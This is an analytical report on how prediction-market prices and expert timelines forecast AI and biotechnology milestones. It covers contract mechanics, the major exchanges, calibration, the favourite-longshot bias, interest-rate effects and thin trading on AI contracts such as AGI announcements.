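# Prediction Market Probabilities and Expert Timelines for AI and Biotechnology Milestones

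## Prediction markets, expert forecasts and the milestones they are asked about

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell claims on future events, and the price of a claim serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The idea comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices pool scattered knowledge better than any central planner can, and Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars published a statement supporting prediction markets in 2007, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026). For a long time these markets were small. University-affiliated non-profits such as the Iowa Electronic Markets capped trades at modest sums, according to White's *Prediction markets are booming. Oversight is barely there*, and Google, Microsoft and the CIA ran in-house trials. The markets have grown enormously since mid-2025, and their listings now include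 milestones in AI and biotechnology.

A milestone is a real-world achievement people care about, such as an AI-designed medicine reaching patients. Anyone who wants to know when one will arrive can look up a market price or ask an expert, and the answers often differ.

### A contract from purchase to payout

Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. Suppose a "yes" contract on whether an AI company will release its next model by 30 June trades at 40 cents, and a buyer takes 100 of them for $40. If the model comes out in time, the exchange pays $100, and the buyer makes $60. If it doesn't, the buyer loses the $40. The buyer can also sell before the deadline. If the company announces a launch event in May and the price rises to 70 cents, the buyer can sell the contracts for $70 and make $30, less fees.

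A contract's price works as a probability because buyers break even on average only when the price matches the true chance of the event. If the chance of a release is p, then 100 contracts are worth 100 × p dollars on average, so $40 is a fair price only when p is 0.40. Traders have a reason to buy if they think the chance is higher and to sell if they think it is lower, and their orders move the price until the two sides balance. That price is the contract's implied probability. It is only a rough estimate because of fees, the wait for the payout and traders' tendency to overpay for long shots.

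The money comes from other traders, since the exchange takes no side. They trade through an order book, a running list of the prices at which people are willing to buy or sell. Hugging Face's *kalshi scraper*, a public dataset of listings from the exchange Kalshi, includes a contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099. In April 2026 the highest offer to buy "yes" was 10 cents and the lowest offer to sell it was 13, a bid-ask spread of 3 cents. A buyer could pay 13 cents to get the contract immediately, or offer 11 and wait for a seller.

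The same order book has a "no" side, where the best bid was 87 cents and the best ask was 90. These prices mirror the "yes" prices because one "yes" and one "no" together always pay exactly $1, so a bid of 87 cents for "no" is in effect an offer to sell "yes" at 13. When a "yes" buyer accepts, that buyer puts in 13 cents, the "no" buyer puts in 87, and the exchange holds the dollar until the outcome is clear. Observers usually take the midpoint between bid and ask as the probability, here 11.5%. That estimate is somewhat suspect, if only because few people will lock up 90 cents for decades to earn 10.

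The title of the Mars contract gives Musk until August 2099, but its rules set the deadline at his death if he dies sooner. A contract's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether it pays, and its resolution source is the body or document those rules name as the authority on the outcome. At Kalshi, a staff member applies the criteria, while at its rival Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency vote on how they apply, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains.

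### Four platforms and what they reward

Kalshi and Polymarket both take real-money trades. Kalshi opened in 2021 as the first fully regulated prediction market in the United States, overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures trading. Polymarket had started a year earlier, using cryptocurrency and without CFTC approval. In 2022 the CFTC fined it $1.4 million and barred it from the American market. Polymarket later returned by acquiring a regulated exchange, and it now runs both the CFTC-regulated Polymarket US and an international site that the agency does not regulate. *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports $1.3 billion in trades on Polymarket US in April 2026, compared with $9 billion on the international site. By November, Polymarket US had 11% of all prediction-market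 volume, the international site had 3% and Kalshi had 76%, according to *Polymarket Trading Volume by Week or Category* (DeFi Rate, 2026).

Both companies' exchanges reward profit, which overlaps with accuracy but isn't the same. A trader makes money by being closer to the truth than the current price, by enough to cover the spread and the delay before payout. Someone who thinks the price is right has no reason to trade, and an expert on an obscure question may find hardly anyone to trade with.

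Manifold runs on play money. Its users write their own questions, which neither of the big exchanges allows, so it can host questions too odd or narrow for a company that depends on trading revenue. Successful forecasters earn a larger play balance and the standing that goes with it, but they have no significant financial stake in being right.

Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities instead of trading, and can revise them when they like. The site combines the entries into a crowd forecast and scores people once the outcome is known, which rewards accuracy directly. A forecaster who agrees with the crowd can enter the crowd's number and still be scored, whereas a trader who agrees with the market price would not trade. According to the *Asterisk* essay, Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on global risks, health and technology over more than ten years, but institutions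 have made little use of them. The essay's author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, may be partial. The author also tried to find out whether real-money exchanges are more accurate than Manifold and Metaculus, but gave up because the platforms had too few questions in common.

### What experts offer instead

Expert forecasts are less uniform in form. The most quoted are executives' public statements, such as a chief executive telling an interviewer that human-level AI is "two or three years away". This is a stated timeline, meaning a date or range that a named person publicly gives for a milestone. Stated timelines seldom include a probability or define the milestone, and an executive's audience includes investors, customers and recruits.

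Researchers who publish a timeline usually explain more of their reasoning, including how they define the milestone, which trend or model they extrapolate, and how wide their range of dates is. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, said in October 2025 that AI systems might overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026. Outsiders can check this claim because it gives a date and concerns a measurable contest. Organisers of panel surveys ask many people the same question and have each give a probability, such as the chance that the milestone arrives by 2030 and by 2040, so that they can average the answers and later score them.

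Forecasts are easy to compare when they give probabilities for the same event by the same deadline. *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, a June 2026 article in Scientific American, compared market prices with specialists' views. On whether 2026 would be the hottest year on record, the forecasts nearly agreed. Polymarket stood at 34% and Kalshi at 32%, while Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist who publishes running projections, put the probability at 28%.

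Polymarket gave a 3% chance that a quantum computer would derive the private key of an existing Bitcoin address by the end of 2026, and a 16% chance by the end of 2027. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought those time frames were probably too optimistic, though he acknowledged that some specialists consider the feat possible within a few years. Chloe Martindale, who works on cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers, said the breakthrough could come this year or in 30 years. Neither gave a probability to compare with Polymarket's, and much of what experts say about AI also lacks one.

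### The events people trade on

Exchanges and forecasting sites host questions about a few recurring types of AI and biotechnology events. Kalshi lists weekly markets on the best AI; the other questions below are invented examples.

| Kind of event | A typical question |
|---|---|
| Model release | Will a named company release its next flagship model by 31 March? |
| Leaderboard rank | Which AI is the best this week, going by the Arena ranking? |
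| Benchmark score | Will any model pass 80% on a named mathematics test this year? |
| Prize | Will the Clay Mathematics Institute pay a Millennium Prize for a proof found by AI before 2030? |
| Company announcement | Will a named laboratory announce that it has built artificial general intelligence before 2028? |
| Trial result | Will a named drug meet the main goal of its final-stage trial? |
| FDA decision | Will the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, approve a named drug by 30 September? |
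| First AI-designed drug | Will the FDA approve a drug designed by AI before 2030? |

In every row, the contract is about an event that serves as a proxy for something larger, and the proxy can be poor. Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors who compare their answers, so a contract settled on it measures popularity with those voters. *Asterisk* objects that AI experts do not consider Arena a credible measure, and that a week is too short a horizon to help anyone choosing a supplier or writing a regulation.

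### How small this corner is

Combined trading volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from less than $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, by Pew Research Center's count. *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) reports $53 billion for July. Kalshi alone had reached $97.8 billion by October, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Volume* (2026).

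These totals look bigger than the sums at stake, because the usual method counts each contract at its $1 face value whatever the buyer paid. The buyer in the example above, who spent $40 on 100 contracts, adds $100 to the volume. Between 20 October and 18 November 2026 Kalshi's volume was $114.8 billion at face value, while traders actually paid $25.4 billion. Much of the gap comes from parlays, contracts that pay only if several results all come in, which cost a few cents per dollar of face value. They took 35% of the money paid. DeFi Rate leaves them out when it splits the volume by subject:

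| Subject | Kalshi, 20 Oct to 18 Nov 2026 | Polymarket (international), 30 Oct to 28 Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | $18.0 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Cryptocurrency | $12.3 billion | $755 million |
| Politics | $1.6 billion | $713 million |
| Technology | $20 million | $39 million |
| Health | $84,000 | $29,000 |

Sport, cryptocurrency and politics made up 94% of Kalshi's volume outside parlays and 91% of Polymarket's. All technology questions, including those on AI, made up about 0.06% of trading on Kalshi. One game between Utah and Los Angeles drew $23 million there, more than the whole technology category did in a month. Polymarket's technology trading was nearly twice Kalshi's, although Kalshi is more than twenty times as large. The skew is greater when parlays are included. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) cites a different tracker that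 puts parlays and sport together at about 85% of Kalshi's trading.

The politics figures come from the month of the US midterm elections, when Kalshi's political volume rose nearly sevenfold. Trading on the 2026 elections still came to only $2.7 billion, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections, according to Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026). Sport's share also rose on Polymarket, from 39% over the period from July 2024 to spring 2026 to 65% in November.

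The best count of markets on AI alone is in *Asterisk*, in a review of both exchanges from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found dozens that tracked AI, with $25 million traded on which laboratory would have the top model by a given date. Health markets have drawn less trading. Kalshi began in 2021 with weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the kind advocates of prediction markets had long wanted, and these averaged $8,000 each in trades.

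### Keeping score

A single outcome can't show whether a 30% forecast was right, so probability forecasts have to be judged in groups. One test is calibration, which means that events given a probability of p happen a fraction p of the time. Take 200 contracts that were priced at 30 cents a month before they settled. If the prices were well calibrated, about 60 should have paid out. If only 40 did, the rate was 20% and the prices were ten points too high. A fair test chooses in advance how long before settlement to record prices, because they drift towards 0 or 100 as the answer becomes obvious.

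The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, which is a useful benchmark. Before polls closed in the 2026 midterms, both exchanges put the Democrats' chance of taking the Senate at about 75%. The Democrats took it, for a score of (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625. Had they lost, the score would have been 0.75² = 0.5625. One of Kalshi's early COVID-19 contracts, on whether German cases would pass a certain level in the last week of December 2021, traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit. Cases passed that level, for a score of 0.94, close to the worst possible.

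A better-calibrated forecaster can have a worse Brier score. Suppose three of ten drug trials succeed. A forecaster who gives each trial a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the drugs that will work from those that won't, and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Another forecaster gives 90% to the three that succeed and 10% to the seven that fail. That forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, since none of the 10% events happened, but has a Brier score of 0.01.

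Both measures differ from the hit rate, which exchanges like to advertise. After the midterms, Kalshi reported that the favourite had won 98% of the races it covered, and Polymarket reported about 98.4%. IBTimes UK's *Prediction Markets Continue to Grow in Prominence With the US Midterms* noted critics' response that most of the races were never close. The hit rate also doesn't take prices into account. A 98% hit rate would show good calibration if the favourites traded at 98 cents on average, but if they traded at 85 cents, it would mean their prices had been far too low.

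Milestone forecasts are harder to judge because each milestone happens only once. The FDA's first approval of an AI-designed drug will not by itself show whether an earlier price of 20 cents was a good estimate. The evidence has to come from the exchange's record on other questions, which are mostly about sport, cryptocurrency and elections.

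## What a contract price says about probability

Reading a 20-cent contract as a 20% chance depends on five premises, and each has its critics.

1. People trade to make money.
2. Their orders push the price to the average of what they believe.
3. That average is close to the truth, because traders bring different pieces of information and lose money when they are wrong.
4. Waiting for the payout costs nothing.
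5. The price has no effect on the event.

Plenty of people trade for reasons other than profit. A shareholder in a drug company might buy "no" on the approval of the company's drug as insurance, knowingly paying more than the bet is worth because it would pay out just as the shares fell. Others bet for fun. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) allows for such traders. If people betting for fun agree on the odds and want their entertainment cheaply, the price stays at those odds. If fans mostly bet on one side, as Red Sox fans might, the price stays accurate only when enough other traders take the opposite side.

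The average belief can also be wrong. Much of the evidence that it is usually close comes from elections. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a long-run study of the Iowa Electronic Markets, whose forecasts beat the polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. But it also cites a study of the 2024 election cycle in which the exchange with the most attention and the deepest trading was the least accurate. Election traders can also use polls, and most AI milestones have no equivalent.

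Nechepurenko's main concern is that a public price can change the event it forecasts. If donors and journalists read a low price as proof that a candidate can't win, their reaction may contribute to the candidate's defeat. After Joe Biden's debate in June 2024, Polymarket's price on his withdrawing rose from about 19% to roughly 50% by the next day, and party figures could see that price as they decided what to do. Nechepurenko concedes that the measured effects of public forecasts on behaviour are mixed and often overstated. The concern is even smaller for the milestones in this report because a price can't change whether a drug works, though a company that sets its own release date could in principle react to one.

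### Price and average belief

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out where the price would settle if traders disagreed about the odds and cared only about expected profit, not risk. Each trader in the model has a fixed sum to spend and puts all of it on "yes" if their estimate is even slightly above the price, or on "no" if it is below.

At a price of 20 cents, a dollar buys five "yes" contracts or one and a quarter "no" contracts. Every "yes" needs a matching "no", so the market balances when there are four dollars on "no" for each dollar on "yes". If rich and poor traders hold similar views, this means that 20% of traders think the chance is above 20%. The general rule is

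π = P(q > π)

where π is the price, q is a trader's estimate of the chance, and P(q > π) is the share of traders whose estimate is above the price.

The rule fixes the share of traders whose beliefs are above the price, but not how far their beliefs are from it. Two markets can therefore both trade at 20 cents and have very different average beliefs. In one, 80% of traders put the chance just under 20% and the rest are certain the event will happen, so the average is about 36%. In the other, 80% are certain it won't happen and the rest put the chance just over 20%, so the average is about 4%. These are the extremes. Manski proved that at a price of π, the average belief must lie between π² and 2π − π². That range is 25% to 75% at 50 cents, but only 0.25% to 9.75% at 5 cents.

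The Marginal Revolution blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called the result a red herring. It argued that advocates of prediction markets had never claimed that the price was the average belief, only that it was a good predictor, perhaps the best, and that Manski had not offered a better way to combine what traders know. The reply is fair, but it makes the case for market prices depend entirely on the markets' track record, which is short for AI and medicine.

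Wolfers and Zitzewitz objected to Manski's traders, who stake everything on the slightest edge. They gave traders a standard textbook attitude to risk, logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. Such a trader with wealth y buys

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, with a negative x meaning a bet on "no". When the price is 20 cents, someone who puts the chance at 22% buys a few contracts, and an equally wealthy trader who puts it at 40% buys ten times as many. The price settles where the bets on each side cancel out, so the gaps (q − π) must sum to zero across traders, which happens only when π is the average of q. If wealthier traders hold different views from the rest, the average counts each belief in proportion to the money behind it.

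The exact match depends on that attitude to risk. Under other attitudes, with traders' estimates spread evenly over 10 percentage points, the price usually came within a point of the average belief. Doubling the spread widened the gap, but the gap stayed small for ordinary levels of caution. It was smallest for prices between 20 and 80 cents. Prices were too close to 50 cents when traders were bold and too far from it when they were very cautious.

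Wolfers and Zitzewitz also looked at real beliefs on the eve of the 2004 US election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents and polls found that about 62% of the public expected him to win. They assumed that traders thought like the public and calculated the average belief that would fit both numbers under 21 combinations of assumptions. Every answer fell between 54% and 59%. This was an easy test, since prices near 50 cents are the least prone to error.

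Wolfers and Zitzewitz also simulated prices using a survey that asked American consumers for the chance that shares would rise by at least 10% within a year. The answers averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 25 points, and with that much disagreement the simulated price depended significantly on traders' attitudes to risk. Beliefs about general AI are probably at least as scattered. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less dependable when beliefs are widely spread, when the price is close to 0 or 100, or when something restricts how much people can trade. Many contracts on AI milestones meet at least one of these conditions.

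### The cost of waiting for the payout

The buyer of a contract pays today and may collect years later. Let d be the value today of a dollar paid at settlement. At 4.5% interest over five years, d = 1/1.045⁵ ≈ 0.80, because 80 cents in the bank would grow to about a dollar by then. Suppose the true chance of the event is p and every trader knows it.

A "yes" contract costs π and pays a dollar with probability p. If a dollar paid at resolution is worth d today, the contract is worth p·d, so buying it makes money on average only if π is below p·d. A "no" contract costs 1 − π and pays a dollar with probability 1 − p, so it is worth (1 − p)·d today. Buying it makes money on average only if π is above 1 − (1 − p)·d. When the price lies between p·d and 1 − (1 − p)·d, neither contract is worth buying.

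For p = 10%, five years and 4.5% interest, the lower limit is 0.10 × 0.80 = 8 cents and the upper limit is 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28 cents. The price can stay anywhere between these limits without giving anyone a reason to correct it. The band is 1 − d wide, about 20 cents here, whatever the true chance. Most of it lies above the true chance for an unlikely event and below it for a likely one. At p = 90%, the band runs from 72 to 92 cents.

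Even someone certain that the event will not happen (p = 0) gains nothing by betting against it until the price passes 20 cents. A 20-cent price on a five-year contract is consistent with any true probability from about 0.3% to 25%.

Traders can sell before the contract resolves, which weakens the argument somewhat. A trader who expects the market price to move toward their estimate within a year ties up money for only that year, and might trade at prices well inside the five-year band. But that trader has to find a buyer and be right about the timing as well as the odds.

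Both exchanges now pay interest on some positions. In early December 2026 Kalshi was paying 3.50% a year on idle cash and open positions to US users with an average balance of at least $250. The rate can change at any time and was 4.05% at launch. Polymarket was paying 4.00% in March 2026, but only on thirteen political events, such as the 2028 presidential election. It said this was to keep "long-term pricing accurate". The list included no events about AI or medicine.

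The relevant rate is the difference between the interest an exchange pays and what a trader could earn elsewhere. Interactive Brokers' *Interest Rates*, which compares the stockbroker's rates with its rivals', lists 2.958% on $80,000 of idle cash as of 13 November 2026, and nothing on $5,000. The table recalculates the band for an event with a 10% chance and five years to run. For Kalshi, it subtracts the exchange's 3.50% interest from the outside rate.

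| Where the contract trades | Rate available elsewhere | d | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exchange that pays no interest | 4.5% | 0.80 | 8.0 to 27.8 cents |
| Polymarket, AI contract | 2.96% | 0.86 | 8.6 to 22.2 cents |
| Kalshi | 4.5% | 0.95 | 9.5 to 14.4 cents |
| Kalshi | 3.5% or less | 1 | 10 cents |

In the last row the band shrinks to a single price, because idle cash at Kalshi earns the same 3.50% and a trader who keeps money there gives up nothing by taking a position. The same five-year question could therefore trade at 20 cents on Polymarket and 10 cents on Kalshi, and traders who know the true chance would have no financial reason to correct either price. This comparison slightly favors Kalshi, because a trader who expects 8% a year from shares gives up 4.5 points even there, which brings back a band of 8 to 28 cents. Professional traders with better uses for their money are the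 most able to correct a price, so the wider bands are probably more realistic.

### Why long shots trade too high

The favourite-longshot bias is the pattern in which unlikely outcomes trade at too high a price and likely ones at too low a price. Researchers have studied it in horse racing since the 1940s. The no-profit band leaves room for the pattern in any long-dated contract but doesn't by itself create it, and economists have proposed several causes. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, lists the main candidates from an earlier survey of the subject:

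- Some bettors enjoy risk and will pay extra for a small chance of a big win.
- People overestimate small probabilities.
- Traders disagree about the odds.
- Some traders know more than others, and people who trade with strangers charge for that danger.
- Fees, and limits on how much money anyone can commit, stop traders from correcting the price.

Disagreement can produce the bias without anyone making a systematic mistake. Suppose that traders' estimates are scattered evenly around a true chance of 10%, and that they behave like the traders in Manski's model. At a price of 10 cents, half of them would want "yes", but the market balances at that price only if a tenth of the money is on "yes". The price therefore rises until it equals the share of traders whose estimates are above it. The same process lowers the price of a likely event.

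In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) present a model which predicts that the longer a contract has to run, the more its price will lean towards the favourite-longshot pattern. They confirmed this with a large set of real transactions. Prices were reasonably well calibrated when a contract was close to expiring but significantly biased when the event was further off, as most AI milestones people care about are.

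The largest recent test, *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), covers 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated what each purchase would have earned if held to settlement. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83% on the money spent, and purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3%. The loss is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain.

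The measured return on long shots also depends on how contracts are weighted. Polymarket groups related contracts under one event, such as a presidential election with a contract for each candidate. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every contract equal weight, long shots lost 6.3%. When they gave every event equal weight, long shots gained 4.1%. Long shots tend to do worse in events that list many contracts and in events that attract the most long-shot money. An AI question such as "which company will have the best model?" usually has a separate contract for each company, so the average for single-contract events may be a poor guide to it.

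On such cheap contracts, a 19% loss reflects only a small error in the price. Across all the long-shot purchases, contracts paid out 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied. The percentage loss matters to a trader, but someone reading the price as a forecast can mostly ignore an error of that size. This figure combines purchases made hours before settlement with those made months before, so it doesn't rule out larger errors in long-dated contracts.

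The study also tested some of the proposed causes. Long shots lost money for experienced and inexperienced accounts, for buyers who posted their own offers or accepted someone else's, and in markets with no reported fees. Accounts that habitually bought long shots did about as badly as everyone else who bought them, so a fixed group of especially bad gamblers doesn't explain the losses. If tied-up money were the main cause, losses should have been smaller in events where Polymarket lets traders use the same cash to bet against several outcomes at once, but they weren't. This is weaker evidence against the cost of waiting as a cause in contracts with years to run, because many purchases in the sample settled quickly and waiting cost those buyers almost nothing.

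In some markets the bias disappears or reverses. In sport, the Polymarket study found that long shots made money on average, although the uncertainty range includes a loss. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier evidence of a reversed bias in betting on baseball and ice hockey. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found that, in contracts on daily maximum temperatures, long shots were overpriced mainly long before the contracts resolved. In the last 1 to 12 hours, favourites were overpriced instead, by nearly ten times as much.

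### Correcting a price from the record

If prices err in a regular way, a reader can correct them. Le estimated the corrections from 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Kalshi, the main source, supplied 64.7 million of the trades. The method, logistic recalibration, fits the formula

logit(P) = a + b·logit(price)

where P is the chance that the contract pays out and logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. If a = 0 and b = 1, prices need no correction. A slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 cents, as in the favourite-longshot bias, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. The intercept a captures any tendency for "yes" to win more or less often than the prices imply across the whole range.

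Le fitted the formula separately for six categories, nine lengths of time to settlement and four sizes of trade, which makes 216 combinations. Political contracts stood out, with a slope of 1.83 between two days and a week from settlement. Correcting a 70-cent price with this slope means raising its odds, 7 to 3 or 2.33, to the power 1.83, which gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. This calculation sets a to zero, as Le does in the same illustration, but a full correction would include it.

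Slopes were higher further from settlement, averaging 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month out across all categories and trade sizes, which agrees with Page and Clemen. The table gives Kalshi's slopes at three distances from settlement. The last column applies the slope to a 10-cent price more than a month before settlement, again setting *a* to zero.

| Category | 12 to 24 hours | 2 days to a week | Over a month | 10 cents, over a month out, becomes |
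|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 2.2% |
| Sport | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 2.1% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 4.8% |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 4.7% |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 6.7% |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 10.8% |

Political prices were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points, compared with less than one point for sport and cryptocurrency. Polymarket's political contracts had the same fault, with an average slope of 1.45. Le suggests that political traders hold strong and opposing convictions, which keep the price near 50 cents, whereas sports traders share a steady flow of scores and injury reports. Weather traders seem to overreact to the latest forecast. In the final hour, the slope for weather contracts was 0.69, so a 70-cent price corresponded to a probability of about 64%. Le acknowledges that these explanations are guesses,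 because the data don't show what causes the pattern.

On Kalshi, large political trades had worse prices than small ones. Trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for single-contract trades. One might expect the opposite, since people with good information have reason to bet more. The difference did not appear reliably on Polymarket.

The corrections are less precise than they look in the table. A simple model based on category, time and trade size explained 87% of the variation in the slopes, and 72% when Le tested it on combinations left out of the fit. But trades in the same event are not independent, and after allowing for that, Le attributes about half of the variation to noise. A correction may also fail to improve forecasts. Qiu and Qiu recalibrated Polymarket's temperature prices and found no statistically significant improvement.

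Three other studies of the same exchanges support the general picture. Le summarises them as showing that prices are informative but have biases large enough to matter financially. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) found a favourite-longshot bias on Kalshi and modelled how it differs between traders who post offers and those who accept them. Becker (2026) traced how money passes between those two groups on Kalshi, separating bets on "yes" from bets on "no". Reichenbach and Walther (2025) tracked calibration on Polymarket over the life of each market. Le used Becker's trade data, however, so the agreement between Le and Becker about Kalshi is not independent confirmation.

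### AI and drug contracts

Le's six categories include neither AI nor drugs. Polymarket's contracts on technology launches fall into a leftover group with celebrity events and memes. This group makes up 42.5% of the Polymarket contracts in the study, which gives no separate slopes for it. The analysis also leaves out trades below 5 cents and above 95, where many contracts on remote milestones trade. It would exclude trades at the 3% price on a quantum computer cracking a Bitcoin key by the end of 2026. The longest time band starts at one month and has no upper end, so it combines contracts five weeks from settlement with any that are years away.

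The closest measurement for AI comes from the Tech category in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket study. The category contains 3,656 settled contracts, 0.6% of the total. Buyers of long shots in it lost 20.7% when each contract had equal weight, with a confidence interval from 5.6% to 35.7%. They lost 18.9% when contracts were weighted by money, but that interval includes zero. Buyers of favourites gained about 0.8% under either weighting. If the long shots had all cost 5 cents, an 18.9% loss would mean that about 4% of them paid out. The usual overpricing of long shots therefore seems to be present in technology contracts, and for cheap ones it amounts to about one percentage point.

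That result averages over all purchase times and gives no separate figure for contracts with a year or more to run. The study has no category for medicine, so its results can't show whether prices on drug approvals are skewed in the same direction.

A correction estimated for one category may not apply to another. When Le left out a whole category and tried to predict its slopes from the other five, the predictions were poor. AI milestones resemble politics in some respects, since people hold strong opposing views about them and the news comes irregularly. But we can't tell from these data whether to read a 10-cent AI contract that settles next year as 2%, as for politics, or as 11%, as for entertainment.

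## Thin trading and informed traders

Corrections like Le's start from traded prices. Some contracts on AI milestones hardly trade, so their prices may come from one or two people's orders. Others trade heavily, but some of the buyers may already know the outcome.

### Four measures of liquidity

Liquidity is how much people can trade without moving the price much. Traders judge it by four numbers:

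- The bid-ask spread is what a trader loses per contract by buying and immediately selling again.
- Depth is the number of contracts on offer at the best price and at prices close to it.
- Volume is the total value of the contracts traded, either so far or in a given period.
- Open interest is the total value of the contracts that people still hold and that have not yet settled.

The volume that exchanges advertise can mislead because it counts the same contracts every time they change hands. If Ann buys 100 "yes" contracts from Ben and sells them back an hour later, volume rises by $200 and open interest returns to its earlier level. Volume is also cumulative, so a large total may date from one busy week months ago.

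Volume and spread can be only weakly related, as in a set of contracts on what the AI company Anthropic will be worth when it goes public. The table uses figures from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* as of November 2026. Polymarket shows the price of buying "no" instead of the "yes" bid, so each bid here is a dollar minus the "no" price.

| Valuation | Volume | Bid | Ask | Spread |
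|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 to $1.50 trillion | $19,467 | 5.1 cents | 7.8 cents | 2.7 cents |
| $1.50 to $1.75 trillion | $67,976 | 62.7 cents | 68.3 cents | 5.6 cents |
| $1.75 to $2.00 trillion | $127,216 | 15.0 cents | 21.0 cents | 6.0 cents |
| $2.00 to $2.25 trillion | $52,326 | 3.2 cents | 11.1 cents | 7.9 cents |

The first and last contracts both trade at around 7 cents. The last has had nearly three times the volume, but its spread is also nearly three times as wide.

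High volume doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Asterisk compared volume and accuracy on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that busier markets were more accurate among those lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. In shorter markets the relationship was not statistically significant. The author suggests that the busiest markets may cover entertaining subjects that attract less informed traders, or that a few people staking thousands of dollars each may account for much of the volume.

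Very thin trading does seem to hurt accuracy. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared exchanges with poll-based models on the 2024 US elections using Brier scores, where lower is better. In the presidential race, the exchanges without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three leading models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Six days before the vote, Kalshi also opened contracts on 24 House districts, and these drew less than $250,000 in total. Kalshi scored 0.241 on those races, worse than FiveThirtyEight's model at 0.192. The presidential scores depend on a single outcome, so they are weak evidence that exchanges are better in general. The House result covers 24 races, but Kalshi's traders had less than a week to correct the prices.

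### A price with $855 behind it

Kalshi lists a contract on whether any company will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person, before 2029. In an April 2026 snapshot, the price was 62 cents, the best bid was 56 and the best ask was 65. Nobody had traded it that day, and open interest was $855. At 62 cents, "yes" holders had about $530 at stake and "no" holders about $325.

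The 62 cents was the price of the last trade, at least a day earlier. The current quote was 65 cents for "yes" and 44 cents for "no", so someone who put the chance between 56% and 65% had no reason to trade. That range widens once traders count the cost of tying up money until 2029. A trader who could earn 8% a year elsewhere, against Kalshi's 3.50% interest, would buy "yes" only if they thought the chance was above 73%, and "no" only if they thought it was below 50%.

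Even that range assumes that people who disagreed had noticed the contract and thought it worth their time, but with $855 at stake, many had probably done neither.

Tiny orders could have moved the displayed price. A buyer taking one contract at 65 cents would have raised the last price from 62 to 65, and a seller accepting the best bid would have lowered it to 56. Someone offering to buy one contract at 64 cents would have raised the midpoint from 60.5 to 64.5 without trading. The effect of a larger order depends on how many contracts are available at each price. Suppose sellers were offering 100 contracts at 65 cents, 100 at 70 and 100 at 75. A $200 order would buy the first two batches and most of the third, leaving the price at 75.

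The prices also fluctuated. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) gives 56% for the same deadline on 28 March. On that day, the probability of an announcement was 51% before April 2028 but 48% before July 2028. These can't both be right, because any announcement before April also comes before July.

In a busy market, traders would quickly remove that inconsistency by buying "yes" for July at 48 cents and "no" for April at 49. The pair would cost 97 cents and pay at least $1, or $2 if the announcement fell between the two deadlines. But if each contract had a 9-cent spread around its price, like the 2029 contract in April, the pair would cost $1.06. The error could then persist because the trade would lose money unless the announcement came in those three months, which was unlikely.

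### Why distant questions attract few traders

All the "yes" holders on the 2029 contract together stood to make about $325, too little to repay anyone for a week of research. Nearer events draw much more money. The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on the release of one OpenAI model. By 28 October 2026, a Polymarket contract on when Anthropic would go public had drawn $6 million, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. Those contracts also pay out within weeks or months, so traders can soon use their money again.

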